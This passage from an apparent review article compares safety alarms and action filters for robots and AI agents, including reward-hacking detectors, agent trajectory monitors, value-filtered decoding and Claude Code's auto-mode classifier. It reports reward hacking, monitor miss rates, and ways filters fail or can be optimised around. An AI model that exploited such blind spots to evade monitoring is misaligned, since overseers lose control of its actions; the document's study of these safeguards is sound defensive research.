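Vicuna-7B dates from 2023, so the example may not apply to current models. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first word of the reply may no longer decide whether they comply. An attack can also succeed often without making refusal rare. For example, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B was still more likely to refuse than to comply with the worst paraphrase of the xenophobia request.

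### How much of the tail is useful?

These cases show that some rare options are useful and that losing them can matter, but none of the studies measures how common such options are. Move 37 is famous because it worked, Huang and colleagues chose which words to compare, and Xu and colleagues looked at models that were already under attack.

To measure directly how many rare actions are harmless or useful, researchers could sample options below a probability cut-off, let the model continue from each one, and judge the results. Khanbayov and Kurban's paired texts come close to this for accuracy, but only for tokens on which two rules disagree. The results would apply only to the situations sampled, because low-probability options may be mostly nonsense in a fragile model at a high temperature but largely refusals in a successfully jailbroken one.

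## How well does improbability work as an alarm?

Trimming removes an unlikely option before anyone sees it. A developer can also use improbable behaviour to trigger an alarm that stops the system or calls a person. A false alarm takes time and attention, but the useful action is still available once somebody has checked it.

Researchers test such alarms by recording many runs, labelling each as a success or a failure, and comparing the labels with the alarm's scores. The detection rate is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that do. The two rates need to be read together, because an alarm that always sounds detects every failure but also flags every successful run.

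### Robots that copy demonstrations

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine scores for detecting failures in robots that had learned by imitation. A failure was any run in which the robot did not complete its task, such as placing a square nut on a rod or folding a towel. The researchers built the scores from successful demonstrations only, because robots can fail in too many ways to collect examples of each.

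The score that did best overall rates the robot's observations rather than its actions. A network learns to map familiar observations (camera images and the robot's own state) to noise that follows a standard normal distribution. For a new observation, it produces a vector Z, and the score is the squared length ‖Z‖². The density of Z is proportional to exp(−‖Z‖²/2), so a longer vector is less probable. The same network can also compute the density of the observation itself, but that score was not among the top two in simulation. Xu and colleagues had expected it to do worse because it depends on a quantity that is hard to estimate.

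They set a separate threshold for each moment of the task, high enough that about 95% of successful runs should stay below the thresholds throughout. This limits false alarms to about 5% of successful runs, if new runs resemble those used to set the thresholds.

When the best score for each task was picked after the fact, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that set off no alarm, so guessing gets 50%. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean catching 76% of failures with false alarms on 24% of successful runs. A developer who has to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

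The alarm worked worst on real robots in unfamiliar conditions. In one test, a robot trained only with white and grey towels had to wipe up a spill with a green one. In another, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel while a spatula lay beside it. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, most scores performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successes. The alarm correctly detected that the scenes were unfamiliar, but the robots still succeeded in 52% to 76% of these runs. Xu and colleagues argue that many of the successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a flag. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but collecting those runs requires first letting the robot work there without a reliable alarm.

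Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, check the scene and the instruction once, before the robot moves. Their detector measures how far both are from those in successful runs, and a small network then decides whether the robot should act, reason further or stop. The method's best F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 87.5%, and they report that it outperformed earlier failure detectors. The small network gave it an advantage over the scores that Xu and colleagues tested, because the network had learned from failed runs as well as successful ones.

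Other scores look at the robot's actions. These robots plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. A method called STAC measures how far the overlapping parts disagree. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that STAC was the only method to exceed 90% balanced accuracy on a simulated pushing task, where it beat several families of detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, STAC came first in only 4 of 16 comparisons. It also usually sounded the alarm later than the time an average successful run took to finish, too late to be of use. (They had left out a slower component of the original system, which checks the robot's progress with a vision-language model.)

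In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found the same inconsistency in newer robot models that take camera images and written instructions. They ran each model about 80 times on each of six real tasks. The table gives some of their results as the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, across all thresholds. A perfect alarm gets 1, and an uninformative one gets roughly the share of runs that fail. That share differs between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

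| Task and model | Spread of action probabilities | STAC | Unfamiliar internal features | Disagreement between plans | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

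On the drawer task, the spread of the action probabilities was nearly the best score for one model and by far the worst for the other. Seligmann and colleagues therefore raise an alarm if either of their own two scores crosses its threshold. They reason that an unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure, and that inconsistent planning can make a robot fail in a scene that looks normal. In these rows, the combination was never far behind the best score, but it was still unimpressive for π0.5.

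None of these tests measured harm. A badly folded towel counted as a failure, while a robot that knocked somebody's cup off the table and then folded the towel correctly would have counted as a success.

### Policies that exploit a faulty reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) proposed an early test of alarms for reward hacking. They trained policies of different sizes in simulations of traffic and a pandemic, using rewards that only approximated the real aim. In one traffic task, larger policies learned to stop a car on the ramp so that it never slowed the cars on the main road. One of the researchers then used each policy's true reward to label it acceptable or problematic, and they dropped the ambiguous cases.

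The alarm has access to a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable. It runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the two policies' action probabilities in the situation the unknown policy has reached. One of the measures is the Hellinger distance, which for a list of separate actions is

H = ½ · Σ ( √p(a) − √q(a) )²

where p belongs to the unknown policy and q to the trusted one. If the trusted policy merges 90% of the time and the unknown policy 10% of the time, H is 0.4. The researchers summarised a run by the average distance or by its range, the gap between the largest and smallest distances.

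Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. They report no single false-alarm rate.

| Task and fault in the reward | Problematic policies | Average distance | Range of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, only part of the road monitored | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
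| Merging, speed replaces journey time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each way of summarising the distance scored below 60% on at least one task. A third detector, which averaged a different distance, scored 45.2% on the pandemic task, slightly worse than guessing. The samples are tiny, so a few more policies could easily change these figures.

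Pan and colleagues also report F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct, at whichever threshold gives the best result. All three detectors reached 0.824 on the first task. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, because seven of them were problematic (2 × 0.7 × 1 / 1.7 = 0.824).

Distance from a trusted policy is a flawed sign of reward hacking. The trusted policies were acceptable but not the best possible, so a policy that managed traffic better would also differ from them. Pan and colleagues add that a policy may learn to get around an alarm used in its training.

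The later experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that an alarm might work better if it compared the situations that policies reach as well as their action probabilities. However, the experiments tested penalties in training, not alarms.

### Language-model agents

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built an alarm for agents that follow a fixed workflow. They tested it on two agents. One directs patients to clinic departments. It looks up symptom keywords, calls a tool that recommends departments, and fetches a checklist from each department. The other agent handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer.

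The method works in three steps:

1. From records of normal runs, it works out which tools follow which, and cuts each run into short chains such as "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics".
2. A language model summarises the conditions for each chain, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
3. A new run sets off the alarm if it contains a chain that never occurred before, or if a language model judges that the conditions do not match.

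The check for new chains again applies the "absent means forbidden" rule and uses no probabilities. Half of the abnormal runs contained new sequences, which came from malicious tool responses or from requests outside the agent's purpose, such as searching for sensitive files. The other half used a familiar sequence wrongly, for instance by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. For the purchasing agent, the alarm caught all 150 runs with new sequences with all five language models. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 familiar-looking runs, depending on the model. The order of the tools doesn't distinguish familiar-looking runs from normal ones, so catching them depends on the language model's judgement of what makes sense.

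Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small network on 5,752 normal plans. The network learns to reconstruct a plan step by step, so that unusual plans produce large errors, and to judge whether a plan matches its task. GPT-5 created most of the abnormal test plans with normal counterparts by inserting one to three steps that did not fit. On a validation set, the reconstruction error alone, which is the part closest to a likelihood score, reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.92 for the full method.

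*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on tens of thousands of runs labelled normal or abnormal. The result is an ordinary classifier, trained on examples of what it should catch. It identified the exact step that went wrong in 54% of cases, compared with 6% for the same model without fine-tuning.

The false-alarm rates in the next table are estimates from the published precision figures.

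| Detector | Abnormal runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic | 93–97% | 3–36% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing | 71–93% | 1–22% |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | about 5% |
| TrajAD | 82% | about 17% |
| Isolation Forest | 70% | about 78% |
| One-class SVM | 71% | about 73% |
| Variational autoencoder | 57% | about 8% |

The last three rows show general-purpose outlier detectors that Advani tested for comparison. They averaged the numerical representations of a plan's steps before checking for outliers, so one strange step among many ordinary ones hardly changed the result. Two of them flagged normal plans at least as often as abnormal ones.

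All these rates come from tests in which nearly half the runs were abnormal. If only 1 run in 1,000 were abnormal, Trajectory Guard would raise about 55 false alarms for each correct one, by the base-rate calculation given earlier.

Many of the anomalies were also odd but not dangerous. The steps GPT-5 inserted for Trajectory Guard included closing a music app halfway through a music task and checking for mast maintenance while a customer was changing phone plans. In the TrajAD data, a third of the abnormal runs contained loops or detours that did not change the outcome, such as cleaning the same object twice. In another third, the agent carried on when the task was impossible or already finished. Catching this waste is useful, but it is weak evidence that a detector would also catch an agent deleting someone's backup.

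An agent's loop may not be improbable, as the repetitive text GPT-2 produced with greedy decoding showed, so an alarm based on the agent's own probabilities could miss it. TrajAD can detect loops because it was trained on examples of them labelled as errors.

Advani's tests on outside data come closer to real danger. Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 abnormal runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal runs, so an alarm that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The runs also came from different sources than the training data, so an unfamiliar format could have set off the alarm even in a harmless run.

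### The record in computer security

Since the 1980s, computer security researchers have designed systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag everything else. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why, despite extensive research, organisations rarely used these systems and relied mostly on detectors that looked for known attack signatures.

Their central explanation is that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter is trained on both spam and ordinary mail. A detector trained only on normal traffic has to treat everything else as suspect, which is safe only if its examples cover everything normal. The "closed world" of the title is this assumption of complete coverage. It fails on real networks because ordinary traffic varies enormously, even within one organisation,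 as people install new programs or move large files.

Sommer and Paxson also stress that an analyst has to investigate every alarm, so even a small false-alarm rate can use up all the available time on a network that carries millions of connections. The alarm is little help in the investigation, because it shows that something is unusual but not whether or why it is an attack. They call this the semantic gap. They recommend, among other things, keeping the detector's scope narrow and deciding beforehand which attacks it should find.

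### What makes an alarm work

A narrow scope helps the alarm work for the clinic agent, whose tools cover 18 departments. If a visit can involve up to three departments in any order, there are 18 + 18 × 17 + 18 × 17 × 16 = 5,220 possible sequences. The 1,300 normal runs in the dataset can't contain most of these, so an alarm that compared whole sequences would flag many ordinary visits. But each sequence consists of a few short chains, one for each department visited, and 1,300 runs can easily cover all 18 departments. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues left out the step that cuts runs into chains, the share of correct alarms with one language model fell from 93% to 44%. Random alarms would be correct about half the time, because the test had equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs.

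The method depends on a fixed workflow. In a further test inside a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in an agent that always goes through the same five stages. One of the planted attacks swapped the last two stages. Liu, Ruan and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test. A general-purpose agent that writes a different program every day has no standard order for an attack to disturb. Detection is also harder on longer tasks. Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.96 on plans of two to five steps and 0.87 on plans of eleven or more, although Advani attributes the drop partly to the network's fixed-size memory.

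Consistent demonstrations help for the same reason. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, some detectors that had reliably caught erratic failures did worse on the pushing task, which can be done well in several ways. A robot that switches between two good plans can look as erratic as one that is failing. The detector STAC allows for this by comparing distributions of possible plans. A simpler version that measured only the distance between plans did worse than the other detectors.

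The alarm also depends on conditions staying as they were when the developer set the threshold. Moving the camera by 10 cm in simulation left the old thresholds usable, but a new towel could make nearly every run on a real robot look like a failure. Developers can't easily predict which changes will matter, and people will probably switch off an alarm that sounds all day in a new building.

Even with a narrow task and stable conditions, an alarm can detect failures only if they differ from normal runs in something it measures. A dropped nut changes the robot's camera image, and a swapped stage changes the order of the tools. But when an administrator's agent deletes `old_backup`, the records of normal work include similar deletions, so an alarm trained on those records would treat this one as routine. It might well sound if the agent stopped to ask the user.

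## Does filtering by estimated harm do better?

A harm filter can remove a likely action that every trimming rule keeps. With a threshold of 0.1, it removes only two of the disk-space agent's options, deleting `old_backup` and reformatting. The remaining four had a total probability of 0.875 before filtering and contributed 0.005 to the chance of harm. After rescaling, the chance of harm is 0.005/0.875, or about 0.6%, down from 8.2%. Likelihood trimming reached 0.6% only when it kept just the two most likely deletions. The harm filter also keeps the options of moving files and asking the user, and makes both slightly more likely.

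In this example, the filter uses the exact chance of harm for every action. In practice, a developer has to estimate those chances, and most problems with harm filters come from the estimates.

### Trimming by value

Value-filtered decoding, the method that Einbinder and colleagues proposed, filters a language model's reply one token at a time. The value V of a partial reply is the chance that the finished reply will be safe if the model carries on writing as usual. The filter keeps the tokens whose value is at least a threshold c, sets the rest to zero and rescales. This is the same procedure as likelihood trimming with a different allowed set:

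A = { a : V(a) ≥ c }

A harm threshold of 0.1 corresponds to c = 0.9. The filtered policy has the smallest KL divergence from the original model of any policy that never chooses a token below the threshold.

If the values are correct, the filter can never lower the expected safety of a reply. Every token it removes is more harmful than every token it keeps, so the removed tokens are always more harmful than average, as the earlier condition requires. Einbinder and colleagues extend this to complete replies by working backwards from the last token. They also prove that after any token the filter accepts, the chance of a safe ending is at least c. Both results require at least one token to pass the threshold at every step.

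Another theorem limits needless interventions, where the filter changes a reply that would have been safe anyway. Suppose the original model answers every prompt safely with probability p. The share of safe replies that the filter changes is then at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

With p = 0.9, the limit is about 11% for c = 0.5 and 1.2% for c = 0.1. (If p differs between prompts, the second factor becomes an average.)

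The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, which change as the model writes. Among replies that end safely, these odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the expected amount after the next bet equals the current amount. With p = 0.9, the odds start at 1 to 9. For V to fall below 0.5, the odds must rise above 1 to 1, which is nine times their starting value. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 9 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by nine, so the odds have at most the same chance of rising that far. For V to fall below 0.1, the odds must grow 81-fold, which has at most a 1 in 81 chance.

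The limit is much less informative for strict filters. When c = 0.9 and p = 0.9, it is 100%. For the disk-space agent, p is 0.918 and the limit is 80%. The true share is only about 5%, because the filter's only needless intervention is blocking the deletion of a backup that nobody needed, which accounts for 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.048 of the 0.918.

### What happens with estimated values

Nobody knows the true values, so Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to estimate them from the language model's internal state. They sampled 16 or 24 replies to each of 5,000 prompts and had Llama-3.1-8B label each reply as safe or unsafe. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar network, adapted to 29 open models, that adds less than 0.5% to the cost of serving a model.

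The limit on needless interventions can fail when the values are only estimates. To restore it, Einbinder and colleagues ran the network on other safe replies and recorded the lowest estimated value in each. They then set the threshold so that at most a share α of those replies would fall below it. This limits needless interventions on similar prompts even if the network is poor. It doesn't guarantee safety, because a poor network leads to a more lenient threshold, which lets more harmful replies through.

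The researchers compared the filter with controlled decoding, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV) without removing any tokens. The table shows the share of harmless replies on three sets of prompts. For the column with noise, the researchers added random errors whose standard deviation was twice that of the estimates.

| Prompts | No intervention | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Value filter with noise | Permitted needless interventions (α) |
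|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 65% |

The filter removed about half to three-quarters of the harmful replies, and it helped even when the harm estimates were very noisy. Across all noise levels, it beat controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons.

These gains came at settings that let the filter change between 45% and 85% of the safe replies. Some of those changes may have been small, and the researchers report that the filter's replies stayed closer to the original model's than its rivals' replies did. They also ran controlled decoding at the weakest of its five settings so that the two methods would have similar thresholds.

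The same model labelled the training data and scored the final replies, so the results would not reveal any mistakes it made consistently. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 91.4% of 280 replies, and an error rate of 8.6% is too high to measure a harm rate of 6.5% precisely.

A hard threshold tolerates small errors because an error matters only if it moves an option across the threshold. If every estimate for the disk-space agent is off by up to 0.05, a filter at 0.1 still keeps the same four actions. Under controlled decoding with λ = 10, even small errors can change the probabilities, and the general limit that Einbinder and colleagues derive allows errors of up to 0.05 to shift up to 24% of the probability.

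An intervention can also make a reply worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model declined and suggested safe hobbies. The filter rejected a token in that reply, and the new continuation began to describe how to make a Molotov cocktail. The safety theorem concerns averages and true values, so it doesn't rule this out.

In practice the filter also depends on what the model is likely to propose. To save time, it samples up to 40 candidate tokens from the original model and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose a jailbreak has made "Sure" the usual first word, and only tokens that begin a refusal would pass. If those tokens have a combined probability of 9%, the filter will find one within 40 samples 98% of the time. At 0.1%, this falls to 4%.

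### Dead ends

The value in that filter assumes the model carries on as usual, while dead-end analysis considers the best that anyone could do afterwards. A dead end is a situation where a bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does next, such as when no treatment can save a patient. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) used the idea to look for treatments that doctors should avoid.

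Let m(a) be the lowest chance of a bad outcome that any later course of action could achieve after action a. The rule limits the probability of a to

p(a) ≤ 1 − m(a)

If a treatment leaves at least an 80% chance of death even with the best later care, a policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. If it leads straight to a dead end, the policy may never choose it. The researchers used reinforcement learning on past records to estimate m(a), the lowest achievable chance of death after treatment a. The reward was −1 for a death and 0 for everything else, so the highest expected total reward after a is −m(a).

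This rule is much more permissive than a harm filter. Suppose the chances of harm in the disk-space table are the lowest achievable. The cap on deleting `old_backup` is then 0.4, and since the agent deletes it only 12% of the time, the rule doesn't change how often it does so. The rule removes only the reformatting, which leaves a 7.7% chance of harm. The cap matters more when training has made a dangerous action very likely. The quantilizer that deleted the backup 95% of the time would have to delete it at most 40% of the time. In general, an action at its cap still adds m(1 − m) to the chance of harm, which can be as much as 25%.

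Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records listed one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for every four hours of care. They trained one network to estimate the chance of death and another to estimate the chance of recovery, and flagged a treatment when the first estimate was high enough and the second was low enough.

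They tested the flags on 2,942 patients whose records they had not used in training. Among those who died, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. It also classed 2.7% of these patients as already in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%.

Clinicians had chosen the flagged treatments, so a model trained to imitate them would copy many of these treatments, and removing its low-probability actions would leave the common ones in place. Identifying a common treatment as bad requires data on its outcomes, not just on how often clinicians chose it.

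It is less certain that the flagged treatments were bad. Clinicians give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a treatment can precede death without causing it. Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors looked very similar before their first flag, and that treatments with better estimated values were available. But those estimates came from their own networks, and the comparison covered only 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors. They had no data from another hospital, and no clinicians reviewed the advice. The evidence therefore does not fully support the claim that 12% of the treatments reduced patients' chances of survival.

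In text, a bad ending is rarely certain, because a model can nearly always change direction in the next sentence. In *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation* (2023), Cao, Fatemi and colleagues describe a version they had developed earlier for language models. It defines a β-dead-end as a point from which the finished text will be undesirable with probability at least β. If a token leads to such a point with probability at least λ, the model may choose it with probability at most 1 − βλ. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the cap is 0.55.

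Cao and colleagues' later method makes it easier to change what counts as undesirable. It splits the harm estimate into a part that predicts features of the finished text and a short list of weights that scores those features. A developer can then avoid a new kind of content by fitting only new weights. They report that the method reduced toxic text more than prompt instructions did in a six-billion-parameter model.

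### Where harm estimates fail

Harm estimates are least reliable for actions that nobody has tried. An estimator learns from recorded outcomes, so for a new action it has to extrapolate from actions that look similar. With few examples, the estimate can be far too optimistic. Fatemi and colleagues guarded against this by judging a patient's condition by the median value over the 25 treatments rather than the highest. They acknowledge that some extrapolation probably remained.

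Optimisation makes the problem worse because it can find the actions whose harm is underestimated. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions, each with a true 30% chance of harm, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A filter that blocks actions with an estimated chance of harm above 10% wrongly passes a given action only 2.3% of the time. But there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 gets through, and an agent that searches for the most rewarding permitted action may well choose it. The noise test by Einbinder and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because the language models they tested weren't trained to get past the filter.

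An estimator can also learn the wrong signs of harm. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) tested several ways of making language models less toxic. These methods damaged the models' handling of African-American English and text that mentions minority groups more than that of other text. The researchers traced this to the training data, where such language was correlated with the label "toxic" even when it was harmless.

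Some developers now try to break that link. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes training data that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar vocabulary, so that the network can't rely on words alone. Labels can still reintroduce the problem. The judge that Einbinder and colleagues used had to label any reply containing a slur as unsafe, even if the reply quoted the word to explain why it is offensive. A filter trained on those labels will tend to suppress discussions of prejudice along with prejudiced text.

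A limit on average errors doesn't prevent this. Suppose a filter changes 5% of all safe replies, and 5% of all safe replies are in one dialect. The filter could change half the safe replies in that dialect and only 2.6% of the others.

### An action classifier in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for the user's approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who must approve everything stop paying close attention. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier that judges each proposed action. According to gu-log (2026), it has more than 20 default rules, covering actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and bypassing review. The classifier works in two stages, and gu-log gives Anthropic's own error rates.

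| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real "overeager" actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. This is probably a sensible trade for a tool people use all day, since they would soon switch it off if it wrongly stopped one in twelve commands.

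If 1 tool call in 1,000 were overeager, the filter would raise 83 correct alarms and about 400 false ones in 100,000 calls, or roughly five false alarms for each correct one. The rule against rare actions in the earlier invented example, which had the same base rate, discarded 104 harmless actions for each harmful one. The filter's miss rate is much less certain than its false-alarm rate because it is based on only 52 examples, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

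An independent stress test, described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found far more misses. Its 128 scenarios varied factors such as how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Claude Opus judged the 253 resulting actions, with human checks.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond what the user had authorised | 27 | 115 |
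| Acceptable | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. On a narrower set of 160 actions, it missed 70.3% and wrongly blocked 31.9%.

besthub.dev says that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The scenarios deliberately tested the limits of what the user had authorised, so they can't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. They do show that a harm filter's error rate depends heavily on the actions it has to judge, just as the reliability of rarity does. Whether an action is harmful can also depend on what the user meant to permit, which may not be clear from the command.

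### A cautious bound

One way to handle unreliable harm estimates is to act on the worst plausible one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. The system keeps several hypotheses about how the world works, weights them by the evidence, and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it too high a chance of harm. The imitator that asks for help takes the same cautious approach to the demonstrator's behaviour.

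Suppose that, based on the evidence, we give a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that another copy of `old_backup` exists and 0.1 to the hypothesis that this is the only copy. Deleting it has a 2% chance of causing harm under the first hypothesis and a 70% chance under the second. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 8.8%, so an ordinary filter with a threshold of 10% would allow the deletion. The cautious filter uses the 70% estimate, so it blocks the deletion.

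If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, their highest estimate of harm is at least the true chance of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the true hypothesis is likely to remain in the plausible set as evidence accumulates. The bound is also harder for an optimiser to get around, because an action must look safe under every plausible hypothesis to pass the filter.

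Filtering by estimated harm leads to more refusals, because almost any action, including asking the user a question, is dangerous under some conceivable hypothesis. A system that takes very unlikely hypotheses seriously will block nearly everything, but one that considers too few hypotheses may leave out the true one and lose the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues present their results as theory and list the practical obstacles as open problems. As with the cautious imitator, a real system could only approximate the ideal version.

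### Using rarity to decide when to trust an estimate

Low probability is useful alongside a harm filter. An action that is rare in the training data may be harmless, but the data contain few examples of its outcome, so its harm estimate is less trustworthy.

Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019), applies this reasoning to learning from a fixed set of records. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the total future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. With fixed records, it tends to pick actions that the records rarely or never contain, because nothing corrects an estimate that is too high. The batch-constrained method also trains an imitator on the records. In the version for discrete actions, it trims the imitator's distribution as min-p does, to remove the actions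 whose reward estimates are least reliable, then picks the remaining action with the highest estimate.

The disk-space agent shows what the combination adds. Suppose the harm estimator has never encountered reformatting and wrongly gives it a 5% chance of harm. The table compares an agent that samples from the permitted actions with one that always takes whichever of them frees the most space. As before, reformatting frees the most, then deleting the backup, then moving files.

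| Rule | Harm when sampling | Harm when maximising space |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8.2% | 100% |
| Min-p at 0.1 | 7.9% | 60% |
| Harm filter, correct estimates | 0.6% | 0 |
| Harm filter, reformatting misjudged | 1.1% | 100% |
| Min-p at 0.1 and the misjudging filter | 0.6% | 0 |

The misjudgement hardly matters for the agent that samples, because it seldom proposes reformatting. Without the min-p rule, which blocks reformatting, it would be disastrous for the agent that maximises space. The harm filter removes the backup deletion, which min-p allows. Using both filters still prevents the agent from asking the user, although the harm estimate for that action was correct.

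A developer could avoid this by treating rarity as a reason for further checks. The filter could decide on common actions by itself and send rare ones to a person, or it could allow only those rare actions that can't change any files, such as asking the user a question.

After reinforcement learning, the rarity check would have to use a reference model trained on the records rather than the deployed policy.

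Fatemi and colleagues object to keeping a policy close to recorded behaviour, because that behaviour may itself be poor. If most clinicians gave the wrong treatment, the better one might be so rare that it gets filtered out. Their method uses the records only to identify what to avoid.

Some systems combine the two ideas by taking their candidates from an imitator. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot arm on a food-preparation task. A policy trained on demonstrations proposed several movements, and a separate safety estimator allowed only those it rated sufficiently safe. The policy is unlikely to propose movements that the demonstrators would hardly ever make, so sampling already filters out some improbable movements.

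Jang and colleagues also address a problem that harm filters have with long tasks. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of failure at every step, its chance of completing 10,000 steps without one is about 0.005%. No action would pass a threshold of 90%, and the chances would all be too close to zero to compare usefully. Under certain conditions, however, the chance of still being safe after t steps from a situation x is approximately

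c · φ(x) · γᵗ

Here γ is the factor by which the chance of remaining safe is multiplied at each additional step, c is a constant, and φ(x) measures how safe the starting point x is relative to others. Because γ is the same for every starting point, a situation with twice the φ is about twice as likely to remain safe over any long period. The researchers estimate a quantity similar to φ for each pair of situation and action, so the filter can compare actions even when failure is almost certain in the long run.

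### Safe actions that filters refuse

Adding rules usually makes a filter refuse more safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that the information a filter receives sets a minimum on how many safe actions it refuses. Many robots compress their camera images and sensor readings into a short list of numbers before they plan. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same numbers, a filter that receives only those numbers must treat both alike.

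To measure this, the researchers sorted recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions in situations that produced similar numbers. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse every recorded dangerous action only by also refusing every safe action that shares a cell with one. The share of safe actions that fall in such cells, which the researchers call the overlap, is therefore the minimum that the filter must refuse.

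The experiment compared three filters on a simulated robot that pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze. The maze had a block in it that appeared only in the camera images. Each filter's threshold was set on held-out dangerous actions so that the filter should accept about 2% of new dangerous actions.

| What the filter reads | Overlap | Dangerous actions accepted | Those due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
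|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own numbers | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Numbers trained for planning and safety together | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Numbers trained for safety alone | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap because they could make different decisions within a cell and were allowed to miss some dangers. Without a filter, the robot also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all its runs ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block. The filter with separately trained numbers reduced such collisions to 7% while still reaching as many goals. The other two had even fewer collisions, largely because they stopped the robot before it could get far.

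The planner's numbers contained almost no information about the block. The filter that used them met its overall target of 2% but accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. A cautious bound over many classifiers would not have helped if they all used the same numbers. Better information isn't enough on its own, since a classifier given the exact positions of the ball and the block still rejected 25.9% of safe actions.

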